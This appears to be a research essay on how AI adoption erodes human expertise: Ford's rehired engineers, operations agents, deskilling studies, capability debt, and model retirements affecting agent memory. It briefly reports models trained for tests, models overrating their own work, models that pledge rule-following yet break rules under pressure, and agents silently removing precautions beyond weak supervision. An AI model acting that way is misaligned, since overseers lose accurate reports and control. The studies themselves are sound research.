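The same limit applies to assistants that search an organization's documents. *Developing an AI Assistant for Knowledge Management and Workforce Training* (Amaram, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for US state transportation departments, which worry about losing senior engineers' knowledge when they retire. The assistant searches more than 500 technical documents and converts charts into text to make them searchable. On 100 questions about road surfaces, it scored 94.4% on a measure of how much of the relevant material appears in the first three results, which is good for finding documents. A new engineer using it would interrupt senior colleagues much less often, but it preserves only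 what those colleagues or their predecessors wrote down.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford's recent experience suggests that written requirements can leave out a lot. In June 2026 Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by "just introducing artificial intelligence" and feeding it Ford's design requirements. According to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. They have reprogrammed the AI tools, and they now train younger staff and run mandatory meetings to find design faults early.

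Many headlines oversimplified this as Ford firing engineers, replacing them with AI and then begging them to return. TTNews reports that many of the 350 were former employees and that others came from suppliers. In a statement printed by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent." Ford (2026), in its own article about its quality work, puts the number hired at roughly 300 and doesn't connect the hiring with any failure of AI. The number who had left and come back is therefore unknown, but it is smaller than 350.

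The link to lost knowledge comes mainly from The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). It paraphrases Poon as saying that experienced workers had left before they could pass their knowledge on to the automated systems. He was vague about why they left. Ford has cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but the article does not show that AI was the reason. FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* mentions layoffs in its headline, but none of the Ford executives quoted in the article mentions them.

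Ford presents the veterans and AI as complementary. In *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, a representative told Rogelberg (2026) that AI had been very important to the company's gains in quality and worked best alongside deep technical expertise. In 33 plants, for example, smartphone cameras check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line and alert the operator to mistakes. This division of labor is sensible because a camera can check every hose but doesn't judge whether the design puts the hose in the right place.

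Ford rose from tenth among mass-market brands to first in a year in JD Power's (2026) ranking of initial quality, which measures problems that owners report in the first 90 days. But Ford also credits a 2023 reorganization, the replacement of about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, earlier work with suppliers and far more software testing. Nobody can separate the veterans' contribution from the effects of these changes. Ford had also issued 51 recalls by late June 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Its chief operating officer describes recalls as a lagging indicator, which is fair because many of them concern older cars.

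The case is plausible but incomplete under the attribution test. Experienced engineers surely knew things that the design requirements omitted, and some of those engineers had left. But Ford has not named a defect that one of them would have caught. The hiring also began around 2023, so at least some of the tools that disappointed Ford were probably much weaker than today's models. The case is better evidence that requirements documents are incomplete than that AI can't use what experienced engineers know, especially since Ford had the veterans improve the tools and kept using them.

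### Diagnosing live failures

An operations agent is an AI system that monitors, diagnoses or changes running systems with some independence. After an alarm, it searches logs and measurements, proposes a cause, runs a check and revises its explanation. Depending on its permissions, it then recommends or applies a fix.

Such an agent should be most useful when the people who could diagnose a system's problems have left but the system still holds clues. In Twitter's outage of February 8, 2023, for example, an agent could have looked up which program produced the message about posting limits and then checked for recent changes to its data, perhaps in minutes. In the slow-server incident in the STELLA report, it could have examined the downstream log processor at the start, because checking one more system takes it very little work. However, it would have learned nothing from Ruth's ticket, and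 an agent running in British Airways' data center in 2017 would have lost power along with the other systems there.

Researchers usually test operations agents by planting a fault in a test system and counting how often the agent finds or repairs it. This gives a clear success rate, but only for faults that somebody thought to plant. An agent that names the right cause nine times out of ten may still do harm if it restarts the wrong server the tenth time, so a company needs separate figures for correct diagnoses, safe repairs and harmful actions. By the formula from the GKN trial, an agent would need 29 successes in a row to establish a 90% success rate on one kind of serious failure. That is far more failures of one kind than most companies will ever see outside a simulation.

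Good test scores also don't guarantee good work inside an organization. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), this is partly because test designers favor tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch AI, the research group that employs the three, therefore gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. In October 2026 the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

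*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a manager choosing an agent from benchmark scores alone would have missed this difference.

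These were research tasks, and an agent may do better at operations, where people can see whether a service has recovered. Some of the weaknesses would still matter. Hong found that the models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. An agent that settles on the first plausible cause of an outage could lose hours, as an engineer can. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent be the only judge of its own diagnosis.

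Epoch could recognize these shortcomings because the people who normally do the work graded the AI's attempts. A company that turns to AI after its experts have left no longer has those people. It can test whether a translated program gives the same answers as the old one, or whether a service is running again, but it has no easy way to check a model's explanation of why the system is the way it is.

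## Whether running operations with AI erodes human understanding

An employer whose experts are still at work can ask them to check an AI's diagnosis. But experts stay expert partly by diagnosing failures themselves, so they lose practice when an operations agent takes over this work. Understanding declines when people leave or stop using what they know, and practice rebuilds it. AI could reduce that practice by taking work from current staff and by giving employers a reason to hire fewer beginners. The decline would be easy to miss because the agent would still be resolving incidents.

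The learning curve with forgetting gives an idea of how slowly understanding could erode. Suppose a team handles ten incidents a month and retains experience at Benkard's aircraft rate of 96% a month, so its stock of experience levels off at the equivalent of 250 incidents. If an agent then takes over eight of every ten incidents, the stock will eventually fall to 50, but it will still be about 173 after one year and 96 after three. A manager who reviewed the agent after twelve months would probably see good service and a team that still seemed to know its systems. The example assumes that nobody leaves and, probably too pessimistically, that people learn nothing from watching the agent.

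### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice than before. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments. Operators who are out of practice overshoot, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment.

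Operators also get worse at diagnosing faults, since people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute for practice because this kind of knowledge develops through using it and seeing the results. Monitoring is hard too, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic controller may also compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control.

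Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so training also has to cover general problem-solving. Ironically, she added, the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

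The paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. Its points about manual control matter little in a computer center, but those about diagnosis apply directly. They also fit the ambulance data, in which paramedics got slower with each day since their last trauma run. An important difference is that the automatic controllers of 1983 followed fixed rules, so people had to handle anything unforeseen, whereas an AI agent can at least attempt an unfamiliar problem.

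### Capability debt

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, uses the term "capability debt" for what builds up when an organization keeps up its output by running down the skills, review and apprenticeships that later work will need. The argument has five steps:

1. AI produces plausible work that seems to replace what people did.
2. Managers conclude that it has replaced the underlying ability as well.
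3. They hire fewer people and depend more on outside AI suppliers.
4. Hidden costs build up, as staff spend time checking output, tacit knowledge disappears and fewer beginners learn the job.
5. When many employers do this, whole industries become fragile.

Rohde calls the managers' mistake "masking" and the later loss "erosion." The distinction is useful because a company that notices the mistake early can still correct it easily. Rohde combines other people's findings and offers no new measurements of either stage. The main field evidence is a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI on their own large projects. That trial used much older models and measured speed, not loss of understanding. Allen suspects that declining skills contributed to the outages of late 2026, but no documented case supports this.

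*Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people weigh the immediate gain in output from AI against the learning they give up and the cognitive debt they take on. The best choice in the model always includes some AI use and some debt, so managers can end up in debt without making a mistake. Better AI increases the debt, while a greater expected risk of a crisis reduces AI use. More skilled people use AI more intensively because they get more out of it. If that holds in practice, the engineers whose understanding matters most in an outage would delegate the most to AI. The model assumes that whoever benefits from using AI also faces the later consequences, but a manager who changes jobs after two years may not.

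### A score for knowledge erosion

Standard calculations of what automation saves leave this cost out. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a way to include it. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, and their score for a job's risk of losing tacit knowledge is

erosion = 0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

Here κ is how far rules and documents can capture the job, IR is how hard the expertise would be to rebuild, and CM is how much damage errors would do. Each runs from 0 to 1. If the total reaches 0.70, the employer should keep the job in human hands. Their example is a job that takes five years' experience and expert judgment, and in which errors are serious. With κ at 0.41, IR at 0.44 and CM at 0.64, the score is

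0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.56

The job therefore passes this check but still has to pass others. The lab's experts set the weights by agreement rather than deriving them from data. The weights don't affect the result in this example, because none of the three components exceeds 0.64, so no weighted average of them could reach 0.70. The result depends on the ratings and the threshold, which are also judgments.

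The formula also gives little weight to whether only a few people hold the knowledge, which is central to the bus factor. The answer changes the score by about 0.03, so Ruth's job would get nearly the same score if ten colleagues had known what she knew.

In another of the paper's examples, sorting and assigning production incidents scores 0.08 for erosion, which seems far too low for work that depends on knowing how a system's parts affect each other. The method still keeps people in that job, because of its other risks rather than the erosion score. The job has no manual fallback and can tolerate only an hour of downtime, and five other automated systems depend on it. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are checking their method against past automation decisions but have no results yet.

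### What people learn with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help affects learning. The study asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. A gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The AI group finished around two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The widest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill closest to handling an outage. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI got better at this kind of question because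 they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
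| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. That suggests the harm comes from handing over the thinking. But people chose their own way of working, and those who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. In that experiment, people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but they may have differed from the others from the start. People also asked more often when help cost them less.

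The programming result applies best to a new engineer joining a team whose agent already handles most alerts. It applies less to veterans, because nobody in the experiment had an existing understanding of Trio to lose. The quiz also came within minutes of the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember in an outage six months later. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience, so the effect was not confined to beginners. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger loss with agents that work by themselves, since even composing a question requires some thought. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

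### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The best-known evidence on veterans comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without AI. The share of these unassisted examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The comparison covers 1,443 examinations, but the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

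A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
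|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a true fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

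Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may therefore be temporary, more like a lapse in attention than lost knowledge. If so, an employer that plans to give up its agent could give staff time to readjust. An employer whose agent fails during an outage is closer to the Polish case, since its engineers would have to switch to unassisted work without notice.

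Both studies concern a visual skill that doctors use all the time. An operations engineer may need a particular piece of knowledge only once a year, and there is no comparable study of rare failures. Skills used this rarely could fade more and take longer to recover.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers also learn how a system works by reading each other's changes before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set out to use AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer. By April 2026, the company had come close to that target and labeled about 90% of proposed changes as written by AI.

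Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without a comment. Although people looked less closely, quality held up by two measures. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, and the number of later fixes stayed flat.

That result is compatible with both sides of the argument. The extra human attention may have been unnecessary, or it may mainly have given people an understanding of the code that the company will miss only in an unusual failure. He and his colleagues did not test what the reviewers understood. Output rose most in newer code and barely rose in old code, so AI may so far have displaced less human work on old systems, where undocumented couplings are most common.

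The shift extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations. The share of changes that a second person reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that showed traces of AI. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI.

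Anthropic relies especially heavily on AI-written code. In January 2026 a spokesperson said AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, according to a Fortune report that Rohde cites. By September the share was over 90% of code contributions, as Infobae reported in October from the company's securities filing. Anthropic sells the tool that writes this code, and the figures don't measure how well its engineers understand what they accept. If relying on AI-written code quickly left engineers unable to repair their systems, Anthropic should be among the first companies to have that problem. Its recovery times with and without AI would be much more informative than the share of code.

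### Fewer beginners

AI's effect on hiring could matter more than its effect on anyone's skills, because a company that stops hiring junior engineers eventually runs out of senior ones. If an engineer needs five years to learn to lead the response to a major outage, a hiring freeze that starts in 2026 will cause a shortage of such engineers from about 2031, and by then few people will connect the shortage to the freeze.

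There is little evidence that AI has already caused this. Rohde cites reports of weaker demand for junior developers, and research showing that demand for labor falls in tasks more exposed to AI, but concedes that these findings don't isolate junior software jobs. Even a clear drop in junior hiring could have other causes, such as higher interest rates or a correction after over-hiring. The Social Security Administration hired almost nobody in 2025 because of a government staffing policy, and it will still face a shortage of experienced staff later.

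Some practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describe juniors who accept AI suggestions without the experience to judge them, and fear that sidelining juniors now will leave too few senior engineers later. One interviewee's organization is creating "AI trainer" roles in response. These are opinions, not hiring figures. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains from AI were statistically indistinguishable across levels of seniority, which does not support the idea that only senior engineers are worth hiring.

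### The case that the loss is small or harmless

People can also learn from AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or to guide their review. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later examinations, though the study included only six doctors. Ruth's successor had nobody to ask about the payment job's start time, but an engineer who joins an operations team now can ask an assistant to explain an unfamiliar program at any hour, without interrupting a busy colleague.

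People who worry about this erosion can also overestimate how well teams understood their systems before AI. The experts in the STELLA report did not know about the couplings that surprised them, and AWS engineers had no procedure for the jam in their lease system. Staff who read an agent's map of a system's dependencies may understand the system better than their predecessors did. A fair comparison is with the partial understanding that teams actually had, much of which was already being lost when people like Ruth left.

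The most serious objection is that a sufficiently capable agent makes the lost skill unnecessary. An invented example shows what this depends on. Suppose a team without an agent takes three hours on average to restore service. With an agent it takes one hour, but if the agent can't solve the problem, the team is so out of practice that it needs ten. If the agent fails in a share *f* of outages, the average recovery time is

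(1 − f) × 1 + f × 10 = 1 + 9f hours

The average outage is shorter than three hours as long as *f*, the share of outages in which the agent fails, is under 22%. If the agent fails in one outage in twenty, the average is about an hour and a half. This is half the original time, even though the team now takes more than three times as long as it used to when working without the agent.

The average can mislead, because a ten-hour outage may do far more than ten times the damage of a one-hour outage. A bank can tolerate a short delay to its overnight jobs, but a long one runs into the next business day. The agent may also fail during the worst outages, for example if it runs in the data center that has lost power, or if many companies rent it from one supplier. Employers would then need either a backup agent that doesn't share these weaknesses or people who have stayed in practice. It seems reasonable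 to let staff lose the skill of fixing routine faults.

A capable agent also makes supervision harder. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster and better than people can, nobody can check each decision as it is made. People can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. They can see whether a payment reached the right account, but they may not notice that the agent has removed a precaution needed only once a year.

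### Why dependence might be hard to reverse

*AI Debris* (2026) argues that organizations often expect human abilities to return once they remove an AI system, but find themselves short of skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in their own judgment.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader argument that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work, people would gradually lose influence, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

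Three of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe apply to operations. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. An AI system can be duplicated for the cost of the computing power, while an expert takes years to train. Employers and workers may also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over ("anticipatory disinvestment"). The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary, which helps make the expectation come true.

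Anticipatory disinvestment is the most convincing of these for operations. It is happening if training budgets and course enrollments fall well before agents can do the work reliably. A company can't easily reverse this, because it needs experienced people to teach recruits and has to accept slower service while they learn.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible, because changes in the economy, culture and government would reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. They think this could end in catastrophe for humanity. The evidence from operations can't settle a claim that broad, but some of it suggests that recovery is possible on a smaller scale. Connecticut and the Social Security Administration brought retirees back, and newcomers revived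 some open-source projects after all the key developers had left. But those recoveries depended on people who had learned their skills elsewhere, and there would be far fewer such people if every employer stopped training at the same time.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Although a halt would make permanent disempowerment less likely, it might leave companies with agents good enough that staff had stopped practicing, but not good enough to handle the worst failures.

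### Measuring understanding directly

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the existing data can't resolve the dispute. Usage records from AI tools cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper claims only that nobody can currently tell whether AI is eroding learning across the workforce.

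Tests without AI would help show whether using it erodes understanding. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website where nothing prevents people from using AI, and linked them to two in-person competitions that ban it. Two programmers can have equally good results online even if one used AI to practice more and the other used it to avoid practicing. The findings are consistent with the in-person competitions' qualifying rounds admitting the first kind of programmer and keeping out the second.

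The equivalent in operations is an unannounced drill with the agent switched off. A large employer could randomly assign similar teams to two arrangements. In one, the agent would handle most incidents by itself, and in the other, people would diagnose incidents before seeing the agent's answer. Every few months, each team would have to fix planted faults without AI on a copy of its system, including faults it had never seen. The employer would record how long this took and the length and cost of all real outages.

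If the first group got slower in the drills, its understanding would be eroding. The employer might reasonably accept that if the group's real outages cost less in total, including those the agent could not solve. The trial should run for at least three years, since a team that keeps 96% of its experience each month would still have most of it after one year. The researchers should also report results separately for people hired after the agent arrived, because they have no earlier manual experience.

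## What is lost when an AI agent's model is replaced

An operations agent that handles most incidents for a year will accumulate knowledge of the company's systems that the staff don't have. If the supplier withdraws the agent's model, the company has to switch to another. How much of the knowledge is lost depends on where the agent stored it.

### Where an agent's knowledge sits

A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold general knowledge such as how DNS works. They contain nothing about a company's private systems unless someone trains the model further (fine-tunes it) on the company's data. Everything else the agent knows about the company is outside the weights, in its standing instructions, the notes it writes after each job, the tickets and logs it searches, and its tools.

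| Where the knowledge sits | After a change of model | After a change of supplier | After the contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The new model has its own general knowledge, usually at least as much | The same | Lost, unless the company runs a downloadable model |
| Fine-tuning | Lost, though the company can repeat it if it kept the data and the supplier still offers it | The same | Only the company's copy of the training data remains |
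| Instructions | The text survives, but its effect may change | The same | The company's own copy remains |
| Notes and records | The text survives, but the new model may read it differently | The same, if the company can export them | Whatever the company exported in time remains |
| Tools | Scripts still run | Scripts still run once someone reconnects them | The company's own scripts remain |

A company's knowledge is least secure in a fine-tuned model. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of it. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs. Companies can also lose access to text they store with a provider. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for the reusable prompts stored on its servers, and told customers to move the text into their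 own code.

### How soon suppliers retire models

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, and requests to the model fail after retirement. Going by the dates in their names, the four Claude models that Anthropic retired between June and November 2026 lasted 12 to 14 months. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of old models and hopes to make them publicly available again, but it gives no date, so an operations team can't plan on regaining access.

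OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialized versions and possibly only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It doesn't always seem to keep to this, since on October 14, 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after it shuts down. Companies that rent a model through another firm's platform depend on that firm's schedule, and one such firm, DigitalOcean, gives only 14 days' notice.

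At 14 months per model, a payment system that runs for 30 years would go through about 25 of them.

### Notes that another model has to read

An agent's written instructions can run on a new model without working equally well. Some designers still expect model changes to be painless. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes packages of written instructions and scripts that run unchanged on any capable agent software, so that "a model upgrade is just a harness change."

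In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested whether one model can use the memory another has saved. They used two small models, Llama and Qwen, and invented 48 long histories, each with 160 questions. The answers were random codes, so that a model could answer only from its memory. Each model saved the histories both as free-form notes and as entries in a fixed form, such as "project A, deadline, Friday." Each then answered the questions using the notes and entries it had saved and those the other model had saved. For comparison, each also answered from the complete history.

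| Memory | Llama reads Llama's | Qwen reads Llama's | Qwen reads Qwen's | Llama reads Qwen's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | 37.6% | 33.9% | 47.2% | 47.5% |
| Fixed form | 84.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 84.5% |
| Complete history (no writer) | 71.2% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 71.2% |

Goyal and Ray emphasize that Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's. A company that replaced Llama with Qwen and kept Llama's notes would see a smaller drop in accuracy, from 37.6% to 33.9%. It would also miss most of the benefit of the better model. With the complete history, the same replacement would have raised accuracy from 71% to 91%.

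So most of the loss happened when Llama wrote the notes, before anyone replaced it. Goyal and Ray trace about 80% of the notes' shortfall to this stage. Ruth's handover notes had the same weakness, since a successor could not have learned about the 3:30 start from them.

The notes were also hard to repair. Working from the old notes alone, the new model never reached 90% of the accuracy it would have had with its own notes. With the complete history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it hit its output limit before finishing. Keeping the original records is therefore an inexpensive safeguard, although they may contain private data that the company has to protect.

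An upgrade can also damage the search that finds old records. Many agents search by comparing embeddings, which are numerical codes that a separate model computes for each passage. After Goyal and Ray upgraded that model, accuracy was 54.5% when they recomputed all the embeddings and 47.5% when they recomputed only half, and the system gave no error message in the second case.

The fixed form did so well partly because Goyal and Ray designed it around the kinds of facts in the histories. Ruth's employer could not have known in advance that it needed a field for why a job starts late. The models were also far weaker than those a company would use in late 2026.

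Larger models show smaller effects. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents lessons that other models had drawn from earlier tasks. GPT-5-mini solved 51.5% of the test problems with no lessons, 51.8% and 52.8% with lessons from two other models, and 54.3% with its own. Most of the useful lessons were general advice, such as testing a change before submitting it. Such advice should transfer more easily than a fact about one payment job.

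When a model writes notes for another model, it can also leave out things it always does. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), notes by GPT-6-Astra more than doubled another model's success rate on robot tasks. But the notes never mentioned closing the robot's gripper fully on a lifted object, because GPT-6-Astra always did this, and the other model did not pick up the habit. Human experts leave out automatic steps in much the same way, as the surgeons did when they taught.

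### Habits and rules

Complete records also have a drawback, because a new model tends to copy the behavior it finds in them. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model take over from another partway through a series of shopping, travel-planning and search tasks. When a larger model received a smaller one's full history of shopping tasks, it checked its work less often, almost as rarely as the smaller model did. Across all three kinds of task, the larger model succeeded 23.7% of the time with the full history and 29.9% with a summary, both lower than when it handled everything itself. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, it did much better with the full history (28.6%) than with a summary (14.7%).

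Most upgrades go from a weaker model to a stronger one. A sensible policy would be to archive the old agent's full records for repairs and searches, but start the new model from a factual summary.

How well instructions made for one model work on another depends on the models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened prompts made with one model worked on all five others, with an average accuracy of 96.7%, while those made with another worked on none. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that instructions tuned for one model lowered the accuracy of others by 1.4% on average.

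The most important question for operations is whether the new model follows the rules under pressure. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same role description, rules and memories of having resisted pressure. They then pressed the models to break workplace rules, for example by claiming that a rule didn't apply. Every model had expressed a strong commitment to the rules beforehand in every run, but their compliance was 97.1%, 94.5% and 93.8%. The first model's rate differed from each of the other two by a statistically significant margin, though one of these differences was barely significant.

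These gaps are small, but a company that only asked each new model whether it would follow the rules would have found no difference. The role description and memories raised compliance by 5.8 points in one model and had no clear effect in the other two. Telling a model that its "backend infrastructure was recently updated" and that its values were unchanged made no clear difference.

### What nobody has measured in operations

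No study seems to have directly measured what an operations agent loses when its model changes. The closest is *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The agent in that study stores what it learns from each incident alongside the application's code, as repair instructions, small programs that watch for known faults, and a summary of the application's structure. After 50 practice incidents, it resolved recurring faults in a median of 282 seconds, compared with 584 for an agent without memory.

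Li and colleagues used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic may retire as early as February 2027. The fault-watching programs would still run with a different model, because they are ordinary code, but that model might interpret the written instructions differently. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving another model the stored memory and repeating the 30 test incidents.

Another option is to build the memory without language models. Agrawal and Babu (2026), in *Incident Memory*, used a fixed procedure to extract 39 playbooks from a log of 24,918 incidents. The playbooks covered 84.3% of the 6,934 incidents set aside for testing, though a playbook can cover an incident without resolving it. The method relies on repetition, so it would not have found a precaution that mattered once a year.

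### An invented example: "resend after 5"

In a hypothetical extension of the payment example, the company puts an agent in charge of the nightly job. About three times a year, the bank fails to confirm that it has received the payments. After the first such night, the agent writes itself the note "No confirmation from bank: resend after 5." At 5:00 the bank publishes a list of all the payments it has received. The model always interprets "5" as 5 o'clock and checks the list before resending anything, although the note doesn't mention the list.

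A year later the model's supplier retires it. The company copies every note to the new model, which replies that it will follow them. It handles two months of ordinary nights without trouble. At 3:40 one morning, a confirmation fails to arrive, and the new model waits five minutes and resends the whole batch. The bank had received the first batch, so several hundred suppliers get paid twice.

This case passes the attribution test. Logs from before the change show that the old model waited until 5:00 and opened the list, the company can no longer use that model, and its way of handling the note would have prevented the error. As with Ruth, the loss was not the only cause, because a payment program that rejected duplicates would have prevented the error whichever model was running.

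### Compared with a person leaving

In some ways a model is easier to replace than Ruth was. The company knows the date in advance, can copy every note exactly, and can run both models side by side until then. But if a missing confirmation comes up at random three times a year, a side-by-side run has only a 39% chance of including one in 60 days, and a 78% chance in six months. Replaying old incidents on a copy of the system and comparing what the two models do is a better test. The company can also question the old model as often as it likes before replacing it, although the results from Kang and colleagues suggest that its logs are more reliable than its statements about what it will do.

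When models give different answers, someone still has to decide which is right. Few staff may be able to do this if they have stopped diagnosing failures themselves.

Replacing a model is also more abrupt than replacing an employee. When a clerk leaves an accounts office, the neighboring clerks stay and send back work the successor gets wrong. If ten teams use agents with the same model, all ten may change on the same day and misread the same note in the same way. In March's simulation, moderate turnover helped partly because most members stayed. A company can imitate that continuity by switching one team at a time during the notice period. Once that period ends, it usually can't consult the old model, whereas Naur's second group of programmers could still ask the first for advice.

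### Whether unrecorded knowledge is lost to every later model

In chip design, engineers used to absorb fragments of a departing colleague's knowledge through reviews and shared work. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, argue without offering measurements that the loss becomes "binary" once AI does the work: if nobody put the knowledge into a form made for AI, "no amount of model improvement can recover the lost expertise."

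They are right that a better model can't read what nobody recorded, as the failed attempts to repair notes without the original history showed on a small scale. But knowledge that nobody meant to record often leaves traces, as the late export did, and a later model may find what an earlier one missed. The records don't need a special format, since both of Goyal and Ray's models answered far better from the complete history than from notes written for an AI to read.

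Traces are often partial, so the loss isn't binary. Missing knowledge can also sometimes be recovered. The Fogbank engineers worked out the impurity's role by making and testing new batches. An agent with a safe copy of the payment system could likewise test a 2:00 start with a late file.
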